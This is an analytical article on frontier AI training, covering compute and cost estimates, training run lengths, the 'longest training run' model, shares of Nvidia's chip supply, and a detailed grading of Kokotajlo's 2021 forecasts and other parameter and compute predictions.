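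No such calculation is possible for Gemini Ultra, because Google has not published the proportions of text, images, audio and video in its training data. Even with those proportions, the cost of training on images would be hard to separate from the cost of training on text in a run that mixes them.

Video generators take far more compute to train than image generators. Stability AI trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 with less than 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI found no image generator that it believed had passed 10²⁵. Meta's video generator, Movie Gen, took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. It bases this mainly on people preferring their output and on both companies having more chips. It estimates that Sora Turbo took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost $1.4 million to $140 million at 40 percent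 utilisation and $2 per H100-hour.

MiniMax is one of the few companies whose split of training spending between language and video is known even roughly. Denain and Wu estimate that training its video generator, Hailuo 02, took about $18 million of compute, or 40 percent of what the company spent on final runs for its 2025 models. Their interval runs from $5 million to $51 million, but a large share is plausible because the Hailuo products brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue.

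All these figures cover only computation. A developer may also have to license films and photographs, pay people to write captions, and store and filter far more data than a text collection contains. Cottier and colleagues left data acquisition out of their cost model, and OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's dataset, so outsiders cannot add these costs to GPT-4's total.

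## How long does training take, and how much of the chip supply does it use?

The final training runs of leading models have mostly lasted between two weeks and five months. The table lists the runs with the best evidence. A chip-day is one chip working for one day.

| Model | Release | Chips | Length of run | Chip-days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text only) | May 2020 | 10,000 V100s | 15 days | 150,000 | Partly measured, partly calculated |
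| PaLM (text only) | April 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 50 days | 310,000 | Google's own figures |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 25,000 A100s | 90 to 100 days | 2.4 million | Leak |
| Llama 3.1 405B (text only) | July 2024 | up to 16,384 H100s | at least 78 days | 1.3 million | Meta's chip-hours |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s | 90 to 165 days | 3.6 to 16.5 million | Outside estimate |
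| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 3,800 to 4,000 Grace Blackwells | about two months, then three weeks | about 300,000 | Mistral and press |

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports a training time of 14.8 days for GPT-3. This is how long 10,000 V100 chips would need at the measured average of 24.6 trillion FLOP per second each, a fifth of their peak speed. OpenAI measured that speed and the total number of operations, but the paper does not list the chip count or the training time among OpenAI's measurements. If OpenAI used fewer chips, the run took longer.

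Google trained PaLM, the language model inside PaLM-E, on its own TPUs. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* gives the chip count, and *TPU v4* (2023) gives the training time of 50 days. Both put utilisation at 57.8 percent, which includes operations that the chips repeated to save memory. Without the repeats, utilisation was 46 percent, according to Google, and this is the figure to compare with other runs.

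The numbers for GPT-4 come from the SemiAnalysis report *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that repeats the leaked details, adds a utilisation of 32 to 36 percent and attributes the low rate partly to failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies. Together these figures imply between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ falls within that range, but it is also based on reported hardware and training time, so it is not independent confirmation.

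### Checking Llama 3.1 405B with the time formula

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to check the run. Its model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, gives 30.84 million H100-hours. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the training compute was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The time formula then gives the utilisation:

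3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (30.84 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 35 percent

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, reports 38 to 43 percent utilization while the chips were training. Meta says they did useful work for more than 90 percent of the elapsed time, which puts utilization over the whole period at no less than about 34 to 39 percent, so the two figures agree.

If Meta had used all 16,384 chips throughout, 30.84 million chip-hours would have taken 78 days. The real run was probably longer, since Meta used only 8,192 chips for part of it.

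During 54 days of Llama 3.1's training, 419 unexpected failures interrupted the job, or one every three hours. Thousands of chips work in step, so a single broken one can halt all of them. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour. Automation has made these failures manageable. In 2021 Meta's engineers had to find and fix faults by hand at least every day or two while training OPT-175B, but training Llama 3.1 required significant manual work only three times in the 54 days.

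Adding chips shortens a run, but with diminishing returns. Training adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of data. Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, so each group of chips had half as much to process between adjustments. Each chip's speed fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP per second, so doubling the number of chips made training 1.86 times as fast.

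### Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 is one of the few recent multimodal models whose developer has disclosed its hardware. The French company Mistral announced it on 6 October 2026. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active (Raschka's catalogue gives 52 billion), and it takes in images and text and produces text. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, rounds this to 4,000 chips and reports that training took roughly two months.

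Mistral has not published the training compute, but the time formula gives an estimate. A Grace Blackwell chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 3,800 of them at 20 to 40 percent utilisation perform 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days. The upper figure is about the compute used to train GPT-4, which took more than six times as many chips and one and a half times as long. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, the range corresponds to 33 to 67 trillion training tokens. The upper token count is implausibly high, so utilisation was probably low or much of the time went to training after the main run.

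Mistral used similar resources for its previous large model, Mistral Large 3. The company says it trained the model, which has 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters, on 3,000 H200 GPUs.

### Why runs last months and not years

A developer with a fixed number of chips could double its training compute by training for twice as long. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why extending a run eventually stops being worthwhile. It considers a developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date and has to decide when to buy chips and start training. Starting earlier leaves more time to train, but the developer could get better chips by waiting.

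Suppose that the compute a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of g a year. A run that starts L years before the deadline then yields compute in proportion to

L × e^(−gL)

Starting slightly later raises the speed of the chips at the rate g but uses up the remaining time at the rate 1/L. The two effects balance when

L = 1/g

A run longer than this gives a worse result than one that starts later and finishes on the same day. The same formula accounts for better algorithms and growing budgets, because their growth rates add to g.

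Sevilla and colleagues took the rates, given here as continuous growth per year, from earlier research. The compute that a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, a rate of 0.28. Algorithms improved 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.54. The compute in large training runs doubled every 6.3 months, a rate of 1.31. Subtracting the 0.28 due to better chips leaves 1.03 for growing budgets.

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate | Longest worthwhile run |
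|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | does not apply | 10.2 months |

The best-known result, a limit of 14 to 15 months, is for the case of chips and algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues added the last row in May 2026 for developers that can spend new money on extra chips during the run. These developers no longer have to wait for a bigger budget, but they may still be stuck with the training method they chose at the start. Sevilla and colleagues corrected the row above it in 2023, but the article's introduction still mentions a limit of less than three months, apparently left over from before the correction.

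One objection is that developers rarely work to a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, and that in any quarter the run with the most compute will be the one closest to the best length. This reply holds as long as companies compete mainly on compute. The argument also assumes that companies buy their chips. A company that rents can wait until shortly before the deadline and then use many more chips for a short time.

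The formula sets an upper limit on the length of a run but predicts actual lengths poorly. With all three kinds of progress, effective compute is highest for a 6.5-month run, and an 18-month run that ends on the same day yields less than half as much. But a three-month run and a twelve-month run each yield 79 percent of the maximum. A developer that stops after three months gives up only about a fifth of the effective compute, and it gets its model to customers sooner, frees its chips for other work and risks less on a plan that may turn out badly. These advantages probably explain why most runs have been much shorter than the limit.

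Much longer runs happen away from the frontier. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models from Spain, estimated that training the 40-billion-parameter model would take about 215 days. The developers shared their cluster with other users and sometimes had to queue for chips. A public project like this cannot count on its budget growing nearly threefold a year, so it has less to gain by waiting to start training.

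### How the limit moves, and how fast runs have lengthened

Faster progress lowers the limit. In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation for chips and algorithms with newer estimates: algorithms improve threefold a year and the compute a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. The rates are the natural logarithms of these numbers, so

L = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.72 years

The limit is now 8.6 months, down from 14.6 months with the 2022 inputs, almost entirely because the estimate of algorithmic progress is higher. That estimate is also the least certain input, with an interval from twofold to sixfold a year. At sixfold, the limit would be 5.7 months. At tenfold, which is outside the interval, it would be 4.6 months.

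Actual training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90 percent interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by compute at release. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a forum post, challenged the original argument. In a reply, an Epoch AI researcher gave a slightly slower growth rate, about 30 percent a year over the last decade, but still considered the argument a convincing upper bound.

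Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The share since 2020 looks smaller. If compute grows fivefold a year and training time 1.4-fold, time accounts for about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to increase the combined speed of their chips fivefold a year, instead of about 3.6-fold, to stay on the trend.

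GPT-4.5 trained for three to five and a half months, which fits the trend for early 2025. If the trend continued, the leading runs would last about seven months by October 2026, but no public data show whether the leading runs of 2026 followed it. Mistral Large 4 took much less time to train, but it also used far less compute than the largest models.

### When does a run begin and end?

These figures treat a training run as a single event with a clear start and finish, which is no longer accurate for many recent models. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *The longest training run* expected this, arguing that when training takes months, developers have a strong incentive to build on models they have already trained, for example by adding layers.

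Training Mistral Large 4 took two months if the run ended with the preview on 6 October, but almost three if it ended with the release of the weights at the end of that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Customers could use the preview while Mistral kept training the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This continued for three more weeks before the weights were released. According to Mistral, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28 to 41 percent in that time, and it needed 30 percent fewer output tokens.

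The start of training can be just as unclear. Kimi K2.5 extends the text model Kimi K2, so its training could be dated from Kimi K2's first step or from when images were first added.

Continued training also weakens the case for short runs. Sevilla and colleagues assume that the developer settles on its algorithms at the start. Suppose instead that it buys its chips at the start but can adopt every better training method as soon as it appears. If algorithms improve at the rate s and chips at the rate h, the best length becomes

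L = ln(1 + s/h) ÷ s

With Epoch AI's newer rates, 1.10 and 0.30, this is about 17 months, twice the 8.6 months for a fixed method. The real limit lies between the two, because a developer can change its data or reinforcement learning during training, as Meta changed the data mix for Llama 3.1, but cannot easily replace the basic design of a half-trained network.

### One run's share of Nvidia's chips

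The analysis firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 2.64 million data-centre GPUs in 2022 and 3.76 million in 2023. Lohn and Musser's figure of 28 million a year was therefore about ten times too large.

Many of these GPUs are small, cheap chips for inference, so a count of units understates a training run's share of the supply, and revenue is a better measure. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $15.0 billion for the year to January 2023 and $47.5 billion for the year after in its annual reports. The table compares the value of each run's chips with Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year the developer probably obtained most of them, assuming $15,000 for an A100 and $30,000 for an H100.

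| Run | Chips | Year of shipments | Share of units | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25,000 A100s | 2022 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 2023 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s | 2023 | 1.1 to 2.7% | 2.5 to 6.3% |

These shares depend on the year chosen because Nvidia was growing so fast. If the chips for GPT-4 came a year earlier, they made up 3.5 percent of that year's data-centre revenue of $10.6 billion. If those for GPT-4.5 came a year later, they made up only 1.0 to 2.6 percent of $115 billion. On any of these assumptions, a single run used a few percent of one year's supply. Google's runs on its own TPUs don't use any of Nvidia's supply.

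Mistral used a far smaller share of the chip supply. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, counting two per chip package, which makes 3 million packages. The 3,800 chips used to train Mistral Large 4 are about 0.1 percent of those packages.

One company can buy a much larger share of the chip supply than one training run uses. Nvidia estimated in its annual report for the year to January 2024 that one customer, which it did not name, accounted for about 19 percent of its revenue through direct and indirect purchases. Omdia estimated that Microsoft and Meta each bought about 150,000 H100s in 2023. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about a ninth as many H100s as it bought that year, which left the rest available for other models, experiments and its own products.

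Chips can also be reused after a run. If an A100 works for four years, GPT-4's roughly 95 days of training took up less than 7 percent of that time. As data centres grow, a run of a given size occupies them for less time. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or one every 32 hours. Lee expected another Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

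## How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI trained GPT-4 for about three months, on chips worth a few percent of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue. Kokotajlo had imagined that the biggest models of 2023 would train for four times as long and use a significant fraction of Nvidia's output. His forecasts of size and compute were much closer, although how close depends on what one counts.

### The 2021 vignette, claim by claim

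Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* as a story, and few of its claims come with criteria for judging them true or false. The table therefore gives each claim two scores, one for the strictest reading that seems fair and one for the most generous.

| Claim | Strictest fair reading | Verdict | Most generous fair reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have multimodal models of about GPT-3's size | Only announced models count, and none was that large | Wrong | Unreleased models and models half as large count, so OpenAI and DeepMind qualify | Partly right |
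| 2023: the biggest have about half a trillion parameters | GPT-4, the leading model, used 280 billion per token (leaked) | Partly right | PaLM-E, the largest dense one, had 562 billion | Right |
| 2023: training costs hundreds of millions of dollars | GPT-4's final run cost $40–78 million | Wrong | Gemini Ultra's final run cost $191 million at rental prices, before experiments and staff | Right |
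| 2023: training takes a whole year | GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days | Wrong | No fair reading gives a year | Wrong |
| 2023: training uses a significant fraction of chip output | GPT-4's chips made up 2.5 to 3.5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for a year | Wrong | All of a big customer's purchases count, and one accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's revenue | Partly right |
| 2024: nothing substantially bigger | Models still in training count, including GPT-4.5 | Probably wrong | Only released models count | Right |
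| 2024: the largest run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4.5, trained largely in 2024, took 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ | Wrong | The highest estimate for a model released by the end of 2024 was 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Right |
| 2025: models have trillions of parameters | Active parameters count, and no published figure exceeds 288 billion | Wrong | Total parameters count, and ERNIE 5.0 had 2.4 trillion | Right |

Under the strict readings, none of the eight claims is right and one is partly right. Under the generous readings, five are right and two are partly right.

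The prediction for 2022 came true later than forecast. DeepMind's Flamingo had a little under half of GPT-3's parameters, Google's largest multimodal model had 20 billion, and Meta (formerly Facebook) had nothing comparable. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its documentation, but it is unclear whether the model could already process images. Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI by then, admitted in a comment under his story that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those available to the public.

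In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2026) credited him with predicting training costs of "$100 million-plus". That forecast is easier to meet than the "hundreds of millions" in his story.

The forecast of a year-long training run was wrong even if training is counted as lasting until release. GPT-4 was released about ten months after its training began, and OpenAI spent most of that time testing and adjusting the model after its main run had finished.

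### Half a trillion of what?

The 2023 size claim can look almost perfect or quite poor, depending on the model and the kind of parameter:

| Model and count | Parameters | Kokotajlo's half a trillion was |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-E, dense | 562 billion | 11% too low |
| GPT-4, active (leaked) | 280 billion | 1.8 times too high |
| GPT-4, total (leaked) | 1.8 trillion | 3.6 times too low |
| M6-10T, total | 10 trillion | 20 times too low |

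Kokotajlo's footnote restricted the claim to dense parameters, which rules out the last two rows. He wrote it before anyone knew that the leading model of 2023 was probably a mixture of experts, so he did not add the restriction to rescue the forecast. The natural comparison is therefore PaLM-E, and by that comparison he was right.

The ceiling held for text-only models too. *Scaling AI*, from CSET, which also published Lohn and Musser's forecast, put the largest publicly known dense models in the range of PaLM's 540 billion parameters. But Megatron-Turing NLG had reached 530 billion two months after Kokotajlo posted his story. It was easy to predict that someone would build a model of that size, but much harder to predict that dense models would then stop growing.

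PaLM-E also does not match the rest of Kokotajlo's sentence well. Google trained PaLM, which supplied nearly all of PaLM-E's parameters, on 780 billion tokens. That took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, a twentieth of the compute in the story. PaLM-E is close to the scaled-up GPT-3 that would have cost about $13 million at 2022 rental prices. GPT-4 matches the story's compute and cost better than PaLM-E does, but it matches the size less well.

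Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, is the model that might match the forecasts for size, compute and cost together. Training it took an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it was dense and Google trained it on 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, it had between 460 and 650 billion parameters. Google later presented the mixture-of-experts design of Gemini 1.5 as new, which suggests that Gemini Ultra was dense. But Google has never published the parameter count, and the compute estimate is imprecise.

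### The LessWrong grading

The most systematic assessment of the vignette is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, which a LessWrong user posted in February 2025. The user extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, on politics and society as well as technology, and scored each for correctness and difficulty. Correctness ran from 0 (unambiguously wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (unambiguously right). Difficulty ran from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (a prescient claim with no trend to extrapolate from).

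| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The post gives totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but its figures for the three years add up to 9 and 7. A commenter noticed this but wrongly raised the overall total to 37. The post's average correctness of 1.43 is also wrong, since the figures for the three years give 1.34.

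The grader spent roughly an hour on all 35 predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and looked things up only when particularly unsure. The evidence given for the compute grade reflects this haste. The grader first cited DeepSeek-V3 to support the figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although that model used only about a fourteenth as much compute. After a commenter objected, the grader switched to Grok-2, which used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither was the largest training run of the period, but Gemini Ultra would have supported the same grade.

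The half-trillion sentence counts as one prediction, although it covers size, cost, training time and chip supply. The post does not give the sentence's grade, since individual scores are in a linked spreadsheet. No single grade could describe it well, because its parts differed so much in accuracy. Oddly, the post uses this sentence as its example when it criticises o3-mini, an OpenAI model that the grader tested on the same task, for merging several predictions into one.

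The grading was not entirely independent either. The grader changed several scores after showing them to the forecaster Eli Lifland, who did not check them all carefully. Lifland was then working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, a sequel to the vignette. The blogger Scott Alexander, who was also on that team, was even more favourable, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right." Alexander immediately qualified this by listing errors about export controls, the board game Diplomacy and propaganda, but he did not mention training time or chip supply.

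### Did models get bigger in 2024?

The grader named "We don't see anything substantially bigger" as one of the three most impressive predictions, along with the compute figure and a claim that revenue in 2023 would repay training costs within about a year. A year later, Collier counted the same prediction as a miss. She acknowledged a shift towards efficiency but said companies had trained some bigger models. Kokotajlo answered "Yep" to a list of misses that included this one.

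The grader and Collier were partly judging different evidence. The grader posted on 24 February 2025, three days before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. By 2026 it was clear that OpenAI had been training a very large model during 2024. Collier did not name the models she meant, but GPT-4.5 is the obvious candidate. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's output as for GPT-4o's, which is hard to explain unless GPT-4.5 was much larger.

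The grader was right about models that the public could see in 2024. *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides by Poole and Mackworth (2023, since updated), lists PaLM at 540 billion parameters in 2022 and Llama 3.1 at 405 billion in 2024. The leading commercial models had probably shrunk. The phrase "we don't see" is also a natural way to describe released products.

The story's next sentence, in which companies fine-tune and distil their models "rather than training new or bigger ones", is harder to defend. Companies did plenty of distilling, but they also trained many new models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. On balance, Kokotajlo correctly predicted a pause in the growth of released models but wrongly predicted that developers would stop building new ones.

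The accuracy of the compute claim also depends on whether unreleased models count. The claim refers to the most compute "spent on a single training run", so a run counts whether or not the model has been released. GPT-4.5 took between 2 and 11 times the forecast amount, and Grok 3, which xAI released in the same month after training it largely in 2024, took about 9 times as much. Since training compute was growing fivefold a year, Kokotajlo's forecast was between six months and a year and a half behind the trend, which is still good for a forecast made three years ahead.

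### Where "trillions of parameters" came from

Kokotajlo told Collier that he came up with the phrase in the 2025 entry by extrapolating trends. He had been looking at Ajeya Cotra's work and noticed how much developers were scaling up their models.

This explains the number better than the story's earlier entries do. If the story's dense models had kept growing by 42 percent a year, as they do up to 2023, they would have reached about 1 trillion parameters in 2025. But Cotra projected that the largest run of 2025 would take 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters, that is enough to train a dense model with about 6 trillion parameters. Kokotajlo was recalling his reasoning five years later, so the match is only suggestive.

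In a 2021 comment under the story, he explained that he meant phrases like this one to imply something about the training compute of the most expensive model. Read that way, the claim did well. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a dense model with about 2 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or 7 trillion at GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters.

If Kokotajlo meant total parameters, his claim was hardly a forecast, since two Chinese models already had more than a trillion when he wrote it, and Lin and colleagues reported one with 10 trillion two months later. The forecast was wrong about dense parameters for every model with a published size, though it might have been right for OpenAI's models. A commenter on *Reevaluating AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo later estimated the size of three of them in "dense-equivalent" parameters and put the largest at 2 trillion.

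The claim that making models bigger was no longer "what's cool" describes 2025 well. The review *AI in 2025* (2025) suggests that the largest models were too hard to serve and that, at the margin, post-training was about 30 times as efficient as a bigger main training run. The figure of 30 is a rough judgement, but OpenAI also chose post-training over a bigger run when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

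### The forecasts of much larger models

The rumours about GPT-4's size were wrong by far more than the uncertainty in the leaked figure. The rumoured 32 trillion and 100 trillion parameters are about 18 and 55 times the leaked total of 1.8 trillion, and more than 100 and 350 times the number of active parameters.

GPT-4's price is enough to rule out both numbers. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens, while Erdil estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million to run, even on the better chips of 2024. A model a third as large would still have cost far more to run than customers paid.

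The claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters kept circulating despite several denials. It came from Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, who said in 2021 that he had heard the number from OpenAI and that the model would not be ready for several years. Sam Altman contradicted him soon afterwards. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* describes its writer's attempts to correct the number, which he had helped to spread. He published a correction in April 2022 that drew about 200,000 views, added a warning to his original article, and corrected the number again that November.

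In January 2023, Twitter posts comparing GPT-3's 175 billion parameters with GPT-4's supposed 100 trillion went viral. Futurism reported that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called the 100 trillion figure "complete bullshit". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, he had already hinted in September 2021 that GPT-4 might differ from GPT-3 more in efficiency and data quality than in size.

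The Metaculus forecasting question *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) asked whether anyone would train such a model before 2026. The 35 participants put the probability at 28 percent. Nobody has announced one, and training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 2,400 times as much compute as training Grok 4 did. One outcome cannot show that 28 percent was unreasonable, but the compute required suggests that it was much too high. On a related question that is still open, forecasters expected the largest model trained before 2030 to have about 1,440 trillion parameters, more than 500 times as many as Kimi K3.

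Dan Hendrycks predicted dense models of about 10 trillion parameters in 2023, but none appeared that year either. PaLM-E had about an eighteenth as many. Hendrycks had spent only half an hour on his list of predictions and asked readers not to take it too seriously. His forecast of what models would be able to do was more accurate. He predicted that in 2023 they would be accurate enough to pass the multistate bar exam, a test for American lawyers. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam that March, with far fewer parameters than he expected.

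### Erdil's two probabilities

In December 2024 Erdil gave an 80 percent probability that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected these models in the first half of 2025. He also gave a 60 percent probability that the largest models would grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

The first forecast cannot be resolved, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes. The available clues mostly favour Erdil:

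- Meta said that Llama 4 Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters, though it never released the model.
- Musk said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had about 3 trillion, and he was in a position to know.
- Musk's figure of 5 trillion for Claude Opus is a competitor's claim.
- In 2026 Jensen Huang presented a "GPT-MoE" with 2 trillion parameters.

A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* argues that Huang's example describes GPT-5, because the example's context windows of 128,000 and 400,000 tokens match the ones OpenAI offers in ChatGPT and to developers. That is a good reason to think Nvidia had GPT-5 in mind, but the company may have chosen a round number for its slides. Even if the figure is exact, 2 trillion parameters is only about a tenth more than GPT-4's leaked total, too small a difference to show whether the forecast was right.

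The commenter on *Reevaluating AI 2027* offers some support for the Opus figure. Input tokens cost $5 for the Claude Opus 4 series and $10 for Claude Mythos 5, the ratio one would expect if the models have 5 and 10 trillion parameters. But 1 and 2 trillion would give the same ratio, and the 10 trillion figure is an assumption. The commenter also doubts that the Amazon chips Anthropic used could serve a 5-trillion-parameter model unless each parameter took up only 4 bits.

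All this concerns total parameters. If Erdil's forecast meant active parameters, there is even less evidence to judge it by, since Behemoth's 288 billion is almost the same as GPT-4's leaked active count.

His second forecast runs until about the middle of 2028 and so far looks likely to come true. Kimi K3 is about one and a half times as large as Behemoth, and the 10-trillion-parameter model that xAI was training in 2026 would be only about five times as large. But developers now have racks of chips that can serve models of more than 20 trillion parameters, so a tenfold increase is physically possible.

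### Was compute easier to forecast than parameters?

One explanation for this mixed record is that outsiders could predict compute and spending, which depend on budgets and chip prices, but not how developers would divide the compute between parameters and data. The clearest numerical forecasts support it only in part:

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
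| OpenAI's 2018 trend, for 2023 | Compute (FLOP) | 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 200 times too high |
| Kokotajlo, for 2024 | Compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ | None to 11 times too low |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 times too low |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Cost | $1 billion | $490 million | 2 times too high |
| Kokotajlo, for 2023 | Dense parameters | 0.5 trillion | 0.56 trillion | 1.1 times too low |
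| Hendrycks, for 2023 | Dense parameters | 10 trillion | 0.56 trillion | 18 times too high |

Compute is not easier to forecast than parameter count in general, since the largest error in the table is for compute and the smallest is for parameters. OpenAI's trend failed because it extrapolated a growth rate without accounting for budgets. Kokotajlo and Cotra considered how much a company would be willing to pay, and their forecasts were far more accurate.

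The explanation works better for forecasters who started from a budget. Lohn and Musser's hypothetical GPT-4 needed less than twice the estimated compute of the real one, but it had about 10 times the leaked total parameters and 60 times the active count. They chose that size as an illustration, not a prediction. A budget and a chip price are enough to forecast compute, but forecasting parameters also requires knowing which scaling law developers will follow, how many users they expect, and whether they will build mixtures of experts, all of which changed after 2021.

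The good compute forecasts were partly lucky. Cotra overestimated spending by a factor of two and underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy by a factor of about 2.5, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. Kokotajlo's success was not independent of hers, because he borrowed her approach to prices.

### Could it have been luck?

Kokotajlo's successes were mostly his easier predictions, so 19 out of 35 is less impressive than it sounds. The LessWrong post *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* multiplies each prediction's correctness score by its difficulty score and reports an average product of 3.37. Dividing this by the average correctness of 1.43 gives an average difficulty, weighted by correctness, of about 2.4, which is between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend". Every prediction the grader marked as plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. These grades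 give some support to the objection that anyone who makes enough vague predictions will get some right.

Kokotajlo conceded to Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years" of some developments. He thinks his forecasts about new chip factories were too optimistic, and he said they were not quantitative enough for anyone to judge properly.

The size forecast, by contrast, was specific and was disputed at the time. Readers suggested 10 and 32 trillion parameters, but Kokotajlo kept to his figure. He told one of them that a dense 32-trillion-parameter model by 2023 would surprise him and make him expect advanced AI sooner. His figure turned out much closer than either of theirs.

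That is still only one success. A size picked at random between GPT-3's 175 billion and the rumoured 100 trillion, with every doubling equally likely, would have had about a one in five chance of landing within a factor of two of PaLM-E. Kokotajlo's equally specific forecast of a year-long training run was wrong.
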